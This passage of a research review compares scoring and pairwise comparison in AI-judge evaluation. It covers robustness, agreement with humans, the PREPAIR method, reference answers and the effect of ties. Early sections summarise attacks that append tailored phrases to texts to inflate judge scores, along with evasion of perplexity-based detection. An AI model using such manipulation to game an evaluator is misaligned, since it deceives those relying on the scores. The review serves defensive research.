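Raina and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the phrase has to work no matter which text it is compared with. The other is that it has to work when the order of the texts is swapped. The judge answers "A" or "B", so the same phrase has to make "A" more likely when the edited text comes first and less likely when it comes second.

They tested the second explanation by keeping the edited text in one position and tailoring new phrases to that position. If the order swap provided most of the protection, these phrases should have worked much better.

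They worked only a little better, if at all. When the text always came first, its chance of winning rose from 41.54% to 50.03% at best, and its average rank improved to 6.17. When it always came second, its chance rose from 58.46% to 62.64%, and its average rank was 7.06. The best phrase for overall quality under both orders had reached 6.97, so fixing the position improved the rank by at most 0.80 places. The best rank, 6.17, was still more than five places short of the 1.03 reached under pointwise scoring.

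The order swap accounts for little of the resistance to appended phrases, at least on this judge. Raina and colleagues conclude that something else about comparison contributes to its robustness, but they do not identify it. The obvious candidate is the need to beat many different opponents, which they did not test separately.

### Old judges and clumsy phrases

These results are for small judges that are now several generations old. Raina and colleagues also tried the phrases for FlanT5-xl on larger models, and the effect was uneven. On SummEval's overall quality, the four-word phrase raised Llama2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, for an average rank of 2.30, but it lowered GPT-3.5's average from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. On TopicalChat's continuity, the phrases worked on nearly every judge.

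A judge that resists a phrase borrowed from an attack on another model may still be vulnerable to one tailored to it. The phrases that Raina and colleagues tailored to Llama2-7B raised its scores at least as effectively as borrowed phrases did. The researchers did not test GPT-3.5 on pairwise comparisons because of the cost, so the largest judges with results in both formats have 7 billion parameters. Borrowed phrases had at most a mild effect on those judges' comparisons.

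The phrases also read unnaturally, which makes them easier to catch. Raina and colleagues used a language model to measure how improbable each text was and flagged texts above a threshold. Half the texts carried a phrase, and the check caught 85% of those with the four-word overall phrase on TopicalChat and 81% on SummEval. Its precision figures imply that it also flagged about 23% and 44% of the clean texts, respectively, so many honest answers would be rejected or sent for review. Raina and colleagues add that a manipulator might adapt a phrase to evade the check.

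No one seems to have repeated this test in both formats with newer judges. The difference in FlanT5-xl is large, but it is weak evidence of how a frontier judge from 2026 would respond to the same kind of phrase.

### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

The other main argument for comparison is that its verdicts match human judgments more closely than scoring does when nobody has tampered with the answers. This matters because a judge that resists manipulation is of little use if its verdicts are wrong anyway.

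Jeong and colleagues tested both methods against 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.41% of the time when it compared answers and 52.29% when it scored them separately. GPT-4 (67.90% against 54.64%), GPT-3.5 (60.65% against 51.55%) and GPT-4o-mini (67.20% against 61.72%) also agreed with people more often when comparing answers.

Ties probably explain much of GPT-4o's 17-point gap. Jeong and colleagues used the whole-number scores that the judge wrote, so two answers with the same score tied. When people had picked a winner, a tie counted as a disagreement, even if the judge slightly favored the answer they picked.

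Suppose people chose a winner in each of 100 pairs, and a judge scored the winner higher in 60 pairs, lower in 10 and the same as the loser in 30. The judge agrees with people 60% of the time if ties count as disagreements, 75% if each tie earns half a point, and 86% if the 30 ties are excluded. MT-Bench also lets people declare ties, so a judge's tie can raise its agreement there, but only on pairs that people also called ties.

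Jeong and colleagues do not report how often the scores tied, but ties may explain one of their results. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini when scoring MT-Bench answers, although it was the better judge when comparing MT-Bench answers and in both formats on the misleading answers in LLMBar. A stronger judge would produce this pattern if it often gave both answers the same high score.

Ties lower agreement between people as well. Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench in 2023, found that human judges agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them, according to *MindTailor* (2026). *MindTailor* found a similar difference with two newer AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave the same verdict in 66% of all comparisons and 82% of those where neither declared a tie.

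With GPT-4o, comparison still does better in tests that handle ties differently, but by much less. For the results in the table, Wang and colleagues used only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous and gave half a point for a tie. RewardBench-Chat has 358 pairs, and people named a winner in every one.

| Test of GPT-4o | How the researchers read its scores | Separate scores (%) | Comparisons (%) |
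|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues | Whole numbers | 52.29 | 69.41 |
| MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues | Whole numbers | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues | Weighted by probability | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench-Chat, Jeong and colleagues | Weighted by probability | 90.22 | 93.85 |

Wang and colleagues' comparison figure also depends on how they read the verdict. It is 86.3% when they use the answer the judge named in each order and 87.3% when they use the judge's probabilities. Some of the smaller gap may come from the choice of pairs, since unanimous pairs are easier to judge. But the RewardBench-Chat result shows that ties do not fully explain comparison's lead. That test allows no human ties and uses weighted scores, which rarely tie, yet comparison got 13 more pairs right than scoring with GPT-4o and also led with the other three GPT judges. The gap was largest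 with GPT-3.5, at 87.99% for comparison and 75.70% for scoring.

Strong judges comparing two answers may already be close to the practical limit of agreement with human preferences. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 200 MT-Bench pairs with a clear human preference. Averaged over both answer orders, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 79.8% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. With other comparison prompts, GPT-4o reached as much as 84.0%. The study did not test scoring answers one at a time.

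Small judges are often more accurate when they score answers separately than when they compare them. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that Prometheus-2-7B reached 81.6% accuracy with the best pointwise method they tested and 75.4% with the best pairwise one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also did better with scores, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. They suggest that a judge has to be fairly strong to make use of a second answer. But when the judges saw both answers and scored each one, Llama reached 82.6% and Mistral 80.4%, both higher than with separate scores. Seeing the second answer seems to have helped these two models when they didn't have to name a winner directly.

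### Mixed results on summaries and conversations

Raina and colleagues also checked how well each format agreed with human ratings before they added any phrases. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they have no relationship. These are the results for overall quality.

| Judge | SummEval: scores / comparisons | TopicalChat: scores / comparisons |
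|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl | 0.246 / 0.546 | 0.362 / 0.388 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.250 / 0.314 | 0.371 / 0.345 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.102 / 0.251 | 0.517 / 0.386 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.525 / not tested | 0.562 / not tested |

Comparisons did better than scores with all three small judges on SummEval, but with only one on TopicalChat. The results for individual qualities, such as coherence, were similarly split. Including overall quality, comparisons had the higher correlation in nine of the 12 SummEval results and tied exactly in two. On TopicalChat, comparisons had the higher correlation in six of the 12 results, scores did in five, and one was a tie.

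In some cases, the choice of judge mattered more than the format. GPT-3.5's scores had a higher correlation on TopicalChat than any small judge's comparisons, and on SummEval they came close to FlanT5-xl's comparisons. Comparing all the texts in pairs takes many more calls, so an evaluator with a fixed budget may do better to pay for a stronger judge and use scores.

### Newer studies of agreement

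Many researchers still treat comparison as the more accurate format. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgment than absolute scores, but the work it cites for this is from 2023 and 2024, and newer results vary with the task.

Essay grading provides an extreme case in favour of comparison. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama-3.1-8B graded essays by English learners. Its agreement with human grades, on a measure where 0 is chance, was 0.633 with comparisons and 0.021 with plain pointwise scores. The pointwise scores were almost useless, so the gap reflects the small judge's poor scoring as much as its ability to compare.

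In software engineering, however, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that even the best methods, which used large models such as GPT-4o, struggled to reach 50% accuracy when comparing generated code. Verdicts often changed when the two answers swapped places.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) is the closest like-for-like test. Twelve open-weight models judged replies to hateful posts on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance, first by scoring them and then by comparing them in pairs. The researchers converted each model's scores into verdicts on the same pairs and measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

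Neither scoring nor comparing was significantly better overall, whether the two replies answered the same post (p = 0.073) or different posts (p = 0.188). Many judges gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs were ties and their kappa was 0. When a judge did vary its scores, scoring could work better than comparing. When judging the coherence of replies to the same post, Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.353 with scores and 0.245 with comparisons.

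The study's reference labels may favour scoring, however. The experts had only scored replies one at a time, so Alali and colleagues also converted those scores into winners and ties. About half of the resulting labels for replies to the same post were ties. Experts who saw both replies together might have chosen a winner in many of those pairs, and the study would have marked a judge wrong for noticing the same difference. The judges were also older models, the most recent from early 2025.

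*LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used newer judges on answers in Romanian. When the judges scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 86% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its source, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed 82%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers directly, it agreed with people 90% of the time, but it was judging relevance instead of faithfulness. The four-point difference could therefore come from the criterion and not the format.

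Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. When Alali and colleagues had judges compare replies for coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. Checking one judge's verdicts against the other's would have missed many of their shared disagreements with the experts.

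## The case for examining each answer alone before comparing

Separate scores hold up better against polished answers that miss the instruction, while comparisons match human judgments more often on ordinary answers. If the two formats fail on different pairs, a judge that used both might avoid some of the failures of each. For example, the judge could first look for faults in each answer alone, so that the other answer can't influence it, and then choose between the two.

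Jeong and colleagues turned this idea into a method called PREPAIR, short for "pointwise reasoning within a pairwise evaluation framework".

### What the judge sees in each call

PREPAIR uses three calls to judge one pair. In each of the first two, the judge receives the question, one answer and some general rules, and writes a short explanation that should identify the answer's critical drawbacks. It gives no score. In the third call, it receives both answers and both explanations and chooses the better answer.

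Take the sky example again, with the version of answer B that sounds more confident but still doesn't explain the red.

| Call | What the judge sees | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and answer A | Explains both colours, with no serious drawback |
| 2 | The question and answer B | Explains noon, but does not say why a longer path turns the light red |
| 3 | The question, both answers and both analyses | A is better |

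B's confident tone is still visible in the third call, but so is the judge's note about the missing explanation, which it wrote before it could compare B's tone with A's.

In one published example, a user asks a chatbot to remind them in 30 minutes to buy milk. The first answer promises the reminder, and the second explains that the chatbot has no sense of time and offers to help set an alarm. When a judge explained its reasoning while comparing the two, it acknowledged that the first answer could not set a reminder but chose it anyway because it sounded closer to the request. Under PREPAIR, the judge criticised both answers, called the promise misleading and chose the second.

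Each analysis depends only on the question and one answer, so an evaluator can store and reuse it. If a third answer to the sky question is added, the judge analyses it once and compares it with A and B using their stored analyses. If someone rewrites B, only B's analysis must be redone. Changing the judge or the analysis prompt means redoing all of them.

PREPAIR needs far fewer extra calls per comparison when it reuses its analysis of each answer. For a single pair in both orders, it takes four calls and plain comparison takes two. For every pairing of 16 answers in both orders, it takes 256 calls instead of 240, although each comparison is longer because the prompt includes two analyses. PREPAIR also works without the judge's probabilities, which the weighted version of separate scoring needs.

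### Results on misleading answers

Jeong and colleagues tested PREPAIR on the 319 pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial. The table gives accuracy in percent and repeats the earlier results for separate scores and plain comparison. The column "Analyses together" shows a variant in which the judge sees both answers and writes both analyses in one call.

| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Analyses together | PREPAIR | Pairs PREPAIR gains over plain comparison |
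|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.35 | 36.05 | 37.62 | 54.23 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | 40.75 | 43.26 | 53.60 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.44 | 48.59 | 61.44 | 70.84 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 68.65 | 78.06 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 78.37 | 80.88 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 86.21 | 86.21 | 1 |

The paper's reported average improvement of 24.48% is an average of relative gains, which are largest where the starting accuracy was low. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on average.

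With GPT-4o, the gain shrinks to one pair, because PREPAIR got four more pairs right in the group that people had written by hand and three fewer in the other groups. Separate scores still beat PREPAIR by six pairs with GPT-4 and five with GPT-4o. The two methods tie with GPT-4o-mini, since 78.05% and 78.06% both correspond to 249 correct pairs. With these three judges, an evaluator concerned only with this kind of misleading answer would gain nothing by using PREPAIR instead of separate scores.

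### How much the isolation contributes

PREPAIR makes two changes. The judge analyzes each answer before choosing, and it writes each analysis without seeing the other answer. The variant that produces both analyses in one call keeps only the first change, so the difference between its results and PREPAIR's estimates the effect of analyzing each answer in isolation.

For most judges, isolation accounts for nearly all the improvement. It contributes 53 of GPT-3.5's 58 extra pairs, 30 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 and eight of GPT-4's ten. Llama 3.1 is an exception, because writing the analyses together gained 41 pairs and isolation added another 30. The paper says PREPAIR consistently outperforms the variant, but with GPT-4o the two have the same accuracy.

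Some of the benefit could come from longer analyses rather than from examining each answer alone, because a judge may write more about an answer when it has only one to discuss.

PREPAIR still outperformed plain comparison with paraphrased prompts for GPT-3.5, scoring 59.88% against 42.32%. The variant with both analyses in one call fell to 35.74%.

A judge can get a similar improvement without examining each answer alone. In another test, which Jeong and colleagues report only for GPT-3.5, the judge wrote its own criteria for the question before comparing the answers. It judged 53.92% of pairs correctly, one pair fewer than with PREPAIR, and combining the two methods raised accuracy to 58.31%. Deciding in advance what a good answer needs may therefore protect a judge about as well as reading the answers separately.

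### The price on ordinary answers

On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 67.20% to 64.10% and GPT-4's from 67.90% to 65.34%. It made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 (60.65% to 61.36%) or GPT-4o (69.41% to 69.50%). All four models still agreed with people more often using PREPAIR than when they scored each answer separately, although tied scores probably explain part of that difference.

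Whether PREPAIR is worth using therefore depends on how many misleading answers the evaluator expects. Let $m$ be the share of pairs that contain one. With GPT-4o-mini, PREPAIR gains 10.03 points on those pairs and loses 3.10 on the rest, so it raises overall accuracy if

$$10.03\,m > 3.10\,(1-m),$$

which means $m$ must exceed about 24%. With GPT-4, the threshold is about 45%. These are rough figures, because they treat LLMBar-Adversarial as typical of misleading answers and MT-Bench as typical of everything else. But few evaluators would expect almost half their pairs to contain an answer as misleading as LLMBar's. An evaluator who cares much more about being fooled than about ordinary errors could still accept a lower share.

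*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes an independent test of PREPAIR with the 11 open models described earlier. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The last two rows are for a different method, in which the judge also sees a reference answer.

| Method | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Plain comparison | 61.7 | 74.6 |
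| PREPAIR | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Separate scores with a reference answer | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 74.9 | 76.7 |

In the test, PREPAIR beat both plain formats on the misleading answers but scored two points lower than plain comparison on MT-Bench. With GPT-4o as judge, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.5% on the misleading answers and lowered it from 79.8% to 78.8% on MT-Bench.

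PREPAIR's benefit doesn't simply shrink as models get larger. The two largest open judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, improved from 73.5% to 82.7% on the misleading answers, though they lost 3.9 points on MT-Bench. All the judges in both sets of PREPAIR results are from 2023 or 2024, so it's unclear whether a frontier judge from 2026 would gain anything.

A better prompt provides some of the same protection without extra calls. Of the three comparison prompts described earlier, the most accurate achieved more than half of PREPAIR's gain on the misleading answers. But it scored 70.9% on MT-Bench, which was worse than PREPAIR.

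### Adding a reference answer

In the last two rows of the table, the judge also sees a reference answer that GPT-4o wrote to the same question. This gives a judge that scores answers separately something to compare them with. Unlike a rival answer, the reference stays the same for every answer, so a manipulator who changes one answer can't change what it is compared with.

The reference answer helped in both formats, on both misleading and ordinary answers. Comparison with a reference was the only method in the table that beat plain comparison on both test sets. Some of this improvement came from the wording of the prompt, which instructed judges to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went beyond it. Adding the reference to the standard comparison prompt with less guidance raised accuracy on the misleading answers only from 61.7% to 66.3%.

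A reference also gives weaker judges knowledge from a stronger model. GPT-4o was 84.5% accurate when it compared the misleading answers itself, which was better than the 11 judges did with its help. But using GPT-4o only for references may be cheaper, because it writes one answer per question instead of judging every pair.

The quality of the reference matters too. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.2% over four test sets without a reference. Its average rose to 85.6% with a reference from GPT-4o and 85.0% with one from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, but the gain was negligible with one from the older Tulu-2-7B, at 83.4%.

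Stronger judges benefit less from a reference. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a reference raised the average accuracy of separate scores on the misleading answers from 84.0% to 87.1%, but lowered it on LLMBar's ordinary pairs from 90.5% to 89.5%. After people corrected some of the references, the accuracy of GPT-4o's comparisons rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But another table in the same paper lists GPT-4o at 88.9% with its own uncorrected references, which would mean the corrections did not help this judge.

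Reference answers have a weakness on open-ended questions, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. A judge that penalises anything beyond the reference could mark an answer down for being original or more complete.

### Scoring both answers in one call

Joint scoring, the hybrid format in which the judge sees both answers and scores each, takes less computation than PREPAIR. Wang and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench and on Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench that consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, including the adversarial ones. The results below use probability-weighted scores or verdicts, without written reasoning.

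| Judge | Chat Hard: separate scores / joint scores / comparison (%) | MT-Bench: separate scores / joint scores / comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 / 70.8 / 79.4 | 83.2 / 86.8 / 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 / 45.0 / 44.1 | 81.5 / 81.2 / 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 / 39.3 / 36.3 | 74.0 / 80.4 / 65.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4 / 43.0 / 50.7 | 81.6 / 80.9 / 33.4 |

Joint scoring did well on ordinary answers, but on Chat Hard, every judge was 9 to 14 points less accurate with joint scoring than with separate scoring. With GPT-4o and Prometheus 2, joint scoring was also clearly worse than plain comparison. This agrees with the PREPAIR ablation. Giving each answer its own number, or its own paragraph, does little to protect most judges if they can see the other answer while they write.

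### Comparing only when the scores tie

An evaluator could also score every answer separately and use comparison only to decide between answers whose scores are equal or nearly equal. This would save comparison calls on the rest.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides some support for this, in a test with GPT-5 as judge and no answers written to manipulate it. On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and had 78.5% accuracy. The saving would be modest, because 59.8% of all 7,000 pairs in the test had tied scores and would still need a comparison.

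A manipulated answer could benefit from this rule in two ways. In the sky example, the more confident B still ties with A on written scores, so the evaluator would compare the two directly, and B would win. Breaking the tie with weighted scores would have kept A ahead. An appended phrase that raises B's score to 7 would instead let B win on score and skip the comparison, where the phrase might not have worked.

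### Passing earlier judgments to a later call

Any method that shows a judge its earlier work risks passing on earlier mistakes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) isolates one form of this problem. Judges scored answers of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, and in one condition the prompt included a score from a previous round. The researchers had drawn that score at random, always below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the answer. The effect is the difference between the average scores with and without it,

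$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{with earlier score}} - \mu_{\text{without}},$$

and a separate condition that mentions a revision but gives no score helps to distinguish the number's influence from that of the surrounding text. The paper's title states its conclusion, that prior scores compromise independence.

Other researchers use anchoring deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives the judge one scored example from the same category before it scores a new answer, which is meant to keep its scale consistent across questions. *SCAN* (2025) derives criteria from a preliminary comparison and then has the judge apply them, partly to avoid comparing every pair of models. However, if the judge favored a confident tone in that first comparison, confidence could become one of the criteria.

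PREPAIR passes explanations instead of scores to the final comparison, but an explanation can also contain a verdict. In the published example about artificial intelligence, the isolated analysis of the robot vacuum cleaner answer ends by calling the answer high quality overall. If an appended phrase or a confident tone led the judge to praise a bad answer this way, that praise would enter the final comparison as the judge's own earlier opinion. Jeong and colleagues tested PREPAIR only against LLMBar's misleading answers, so its resistance to appended phrases is unknown.

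## Do comparisons flip more because of bias or because scores allow ties?

Much of the case for separate scoring is that style edits flipped about 35% of comparisons but only about 9% of rankings from scores. The judges may have given style more weight when they saw two answers side by side. But the same gap could appear if they were equally biased in both formats and their scores often tied, because an edit that moves an answer from a loss to a tie helps it but doesn't count as a flip.

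Tripathi and colleagues report how often each format produced ties on the formatting test, using pairs in which both answers followed all the rules.

| Judge | Ties in comparison (%) | Ties with separate scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3 | 88.0 |

Formatting was the only criterion, so a tie is the correct result, and the scores did much better than the comparisons. But the judges may have tied these answers because they ignored style, or because the scale was too coarse to show a small preference for it.

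The paper is also unclear about what counts as a tie. It defines a tie as two identical scores, but it also says that scores are probability-weighted averages, such as 5.83 or 5.86, which almost never match exactly. The tie rates therefore probably come from rounded or whole-number scores. The paper does not say whether the 9% flip rate uses those scores too, or how it treats ties.

If the flip rate uses unrounded averages, there were hardly any ties and the 9% reflects real resistance. If it uses rounded scores, ties could explain a lot. Suppose a share $t$ of the pairs tied before the edit, and these pairs stayed in the total but never counted as flips. The flip rate among the other pairs would then be

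$$\frac{9.3\%}{1-t},$$

which reaches the comparison average of 35.2% when $t$ is about 74%. The required share would be lower still if some edits turned losses into ties. Every pointwise tie rate in the table is above 74%, but those pairs were equal by design. The flip rates come from MT-Bench, whose answers are by models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B and should tie less often.

### Ten pairs with the same bias

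An invented example shows how much allowing ties can, by itself, affect the number of flips. A judge sees ten pairs of answers whose quality gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. An edit raises the judge's rating of each weaker answer by 0.35. One evaluator forces the judge to choose a winner, while another treats any difference under 0.5 as a tie.

| Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit | Forced choice | Differences under 0.5 count as ties |
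|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | Flips | Still a tie |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | Flips | Still a tie |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | Flips | Still a tie |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | Same winner | Still a tie |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | Same winner | Win becomes a tie |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | Same winner | Win becomes a tie |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | Same winner | Win becomes a tie |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | Same winner | Win becomes a tie |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | Same winner | Same winner |
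| 1.0 | 0.65 | Same winner | Same winner |

The flip rate is 30% with forced choice and zero with the tie band, although the edit had the same effect on the judge in both cases. The tie band did not protect the better answers, because four of their six wins became ties.

Giving half a point for a tie shows the damage in both columns. The better answers drop from 10 points to 7 with forced choice, and from 8 (six wins and four ties) to 6 (two wins and eight ties) with the tie band. An evaluator could also report each kind of change separately. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does this for judges that can answer A, B or neither. After adding noise to a text, it counts the verdicts that change from neither to a side, from a side to neither, and from one side to the other. Only the last kind is a flip in Tripathi and colleagues' sense.

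Real judges can have tie bands as wide as the one in the example, even on a fine scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Its scores tied on 66.5% of pairs of similar answers, while the reference labels tied on 16.1%, so most of its ties were between answers with different reference labels.

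The treatment of ties also changed the gap between the two formats in that study. On the 7,000 matched pairs, GPT-5's comparisons agreed with the labels 81.1% of the time when it named a winner, and its scores agreed 75.2% of the time when they differed. These two figures cover different sets of pairs, because the scores tied far more often. With half credit for ties, agreement was 80.6% for comparisons and 60.5% for scores, which widened the gap from six points to 20. These answers had not been manipulated, but the same arithmetic applies to manipulated answers.

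### Results that ties cannot explain

Jeong and colleagues avoid the problem in their test on misleading answers from LLMBar-Adversarial. They weighted the judges' scores by probability, and people had picked a winner in every pair. Comparison was still less accurate than scoring for each of the five judges.

With the same kind of scores, GPT-4o-mini was ten points more accurate when scoring than when comparing on the misleading answers, but four points less accurate on the ordinary answers in RewardBench-Chat (91.90% against 96.09%). If the treatment of ties alone had produced the gap, it should have favoured the same format both times, so something about the misleading answers must matter too. These figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so they do not show what happens when someone edits an answer.

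The harder formatting test, which uses assertive rule-breaking answers, does involve an edit. A judge was right only if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so a tie counted as an error and an evaluation format could not look resistant by turning wins into ties. Under that rule, the tie-band evaluator in the ten-pair example would have fallen from six in ten correct to two in ten. In the formatting test itself, however, separate scores stayed almost as accurate, while comparisons became much less accurate.

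Equal bias could still explain this result if most of the pairs that comparisons got wrong because of the edit were pairs the scores had already tied before it. The scores usually identified the compliant answer, so such ties were limited, but the scores were less reliable when the other answer had broken only one rule. Comparisons also lost the most accuracy on answers with one or two broken rules. Ties may therefore explain part of the difference even here, though probably not all of it.

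### A model of the verdict

It helps to write down everything that could raise a flip rate. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $s$ the strength of its style, as before. The judge's preference for A over B is

$$D = (q_A - q_B) + w\,(s_A - s_B) + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the weight on style and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The judge picks A if $D$ is above $\tau$, picks B if $D$ is below $-\tau$, and otherwise declares a tie. Each format can have its own $w$, $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Running both orders and averaging removes a constant preference for one position, so the model leaves position out.

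Suppose answer A leads answer B by 0.5 on quality, and an edit puts B ahead by 1 on style. The table shows how often each answer wins before and after the edit if the noise is normally distributed.

| Judge | $w$ | $\sigma$ | $\tau$ | A wins, before / after (%) | B wins, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 95.2 / 84.1 | 4.8 / 15.9 |
| More noise | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 69.1 / 61.8 | 30.9 / 38.2 |
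| Wide tie band | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50.0 / 25.2 | under 0.1 / 0.4 |
| More weight on style | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 95.2 / 25.2 | 4.8 / 74.8 |

The edit gained B 11 points with the first judge and only seven with the noisy one. But B won 16% of the time after the edit with the first judge and 38% with the noisy one, so counting only those wins makes the noisy judge look more than twice as easy to manipulate. The same count makes the judge with the wide tie band look almost impossible to manipulate, although A lost half its wins.

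The style weight can be separated from the other two by finding the quality lead at which the edit exactly cancels A's advantage. A and B win equally often when the average of $D$ is zero, or

$$q_A - q_B = w\,(s_B - s_A).$$

Neither $\sigma$ nor $\tau$ appears in this equation, so changing the noise or the width of the tie band doesn't move the break-even point. More noise makes the judge less predictable on both sides of that point, and a wider tie band turns some of each answer's wins into ties. The break-even point is 0.2 for the first three judges in the table and 0.7 for the last. In the ten-pair example, it is 0.35 for both evaluators.

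An experimenter could make the same stylistic edit to the weaker answer in many pairs and find the largest quality gap the edit can overcome in each format. If that gap is larger in comparison than in scoring, judges give style more weight when they compare. The quality gaps must be measured without the judge, for example by using human ratings or counting the rules each answer breaks. Using the judge's own scores would assume from the start that scoring is the correct format.

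The model assumes that quality has the same weight in both formats. If comparison also makes a judge more sensitive to quality, the break-even point measures the weight on style relative to the weight on quality. That ratio still matters to a manipulator because it determines how much worse an answer can be and still win.

The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model has a separate parameter for ties. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI models by the hypotheses they propose, uses it to turn verdicts into a leaderboard. Researchers could estimate the tie rate and the effect of style separately by adding a term for the style edit and fitting a model like this to both formats.

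### How often verdicts change without an edit

For some judges, the noise term is not small. In Yagubyan's trials, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 unedited pairs 50 times each. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but about half the questions accounted for most of the flips. The 14 steadier questions averaged 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question judged by GPT-4.1-mini. A rate that high is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

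Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote makes the result more consistent, but it can take many runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised that to 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 unstable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

A majority verdict can be stable across repeated runs and still be biased. In the model above, averaging many runs shrinks $\sigma$ but does not change $w$, so a judge that overvalues confidence will overvalue it more consistently. Evaluators can use this to check whether an edit's apparent effect comes from noise. If the effect disappears once each verdict is a majority of 11 runs, the cause was mostly noise.

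Yagubyan argues that comparison exaggerates small differences, since the judges named winners even though the average score gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. But repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores would vary by about 0.85, more than twice the larger gap. Rankings from single scores would therefore often have changed on a rerun too, or ended in a tie. Yagubyan reports no flip rate for scores, so the study does not show that comparison is less stable than scoring.

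Position bias probably also accounts for some of the 13.6%, since the answer order varied. At temperature 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most probable next token, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small technical variations in how the provider runs the model. If the order still varied in that test, position could also explain some of them.

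*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates position bias from random noise in four small open judges from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. For these judges, a study that varied the order and called every change "noise" would be measuring only position bias, which more runs in the same order would not reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also describes position bias as a systematic shift, which varied between the models being evaluated.

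### A newer study that subtracts the noise

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, build the correction into their measure. They sent each original comparison to the judge twice and each manipulated version once. If $CR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat, and $RR$ is the share that stay the same after the manipulation, the effect of the manipulation is the excess

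$$E = CR - RR.$$

A judge that changes 9% of its verdicts on a repeat and 14% after a manipulation has an excess of five points, not 14.

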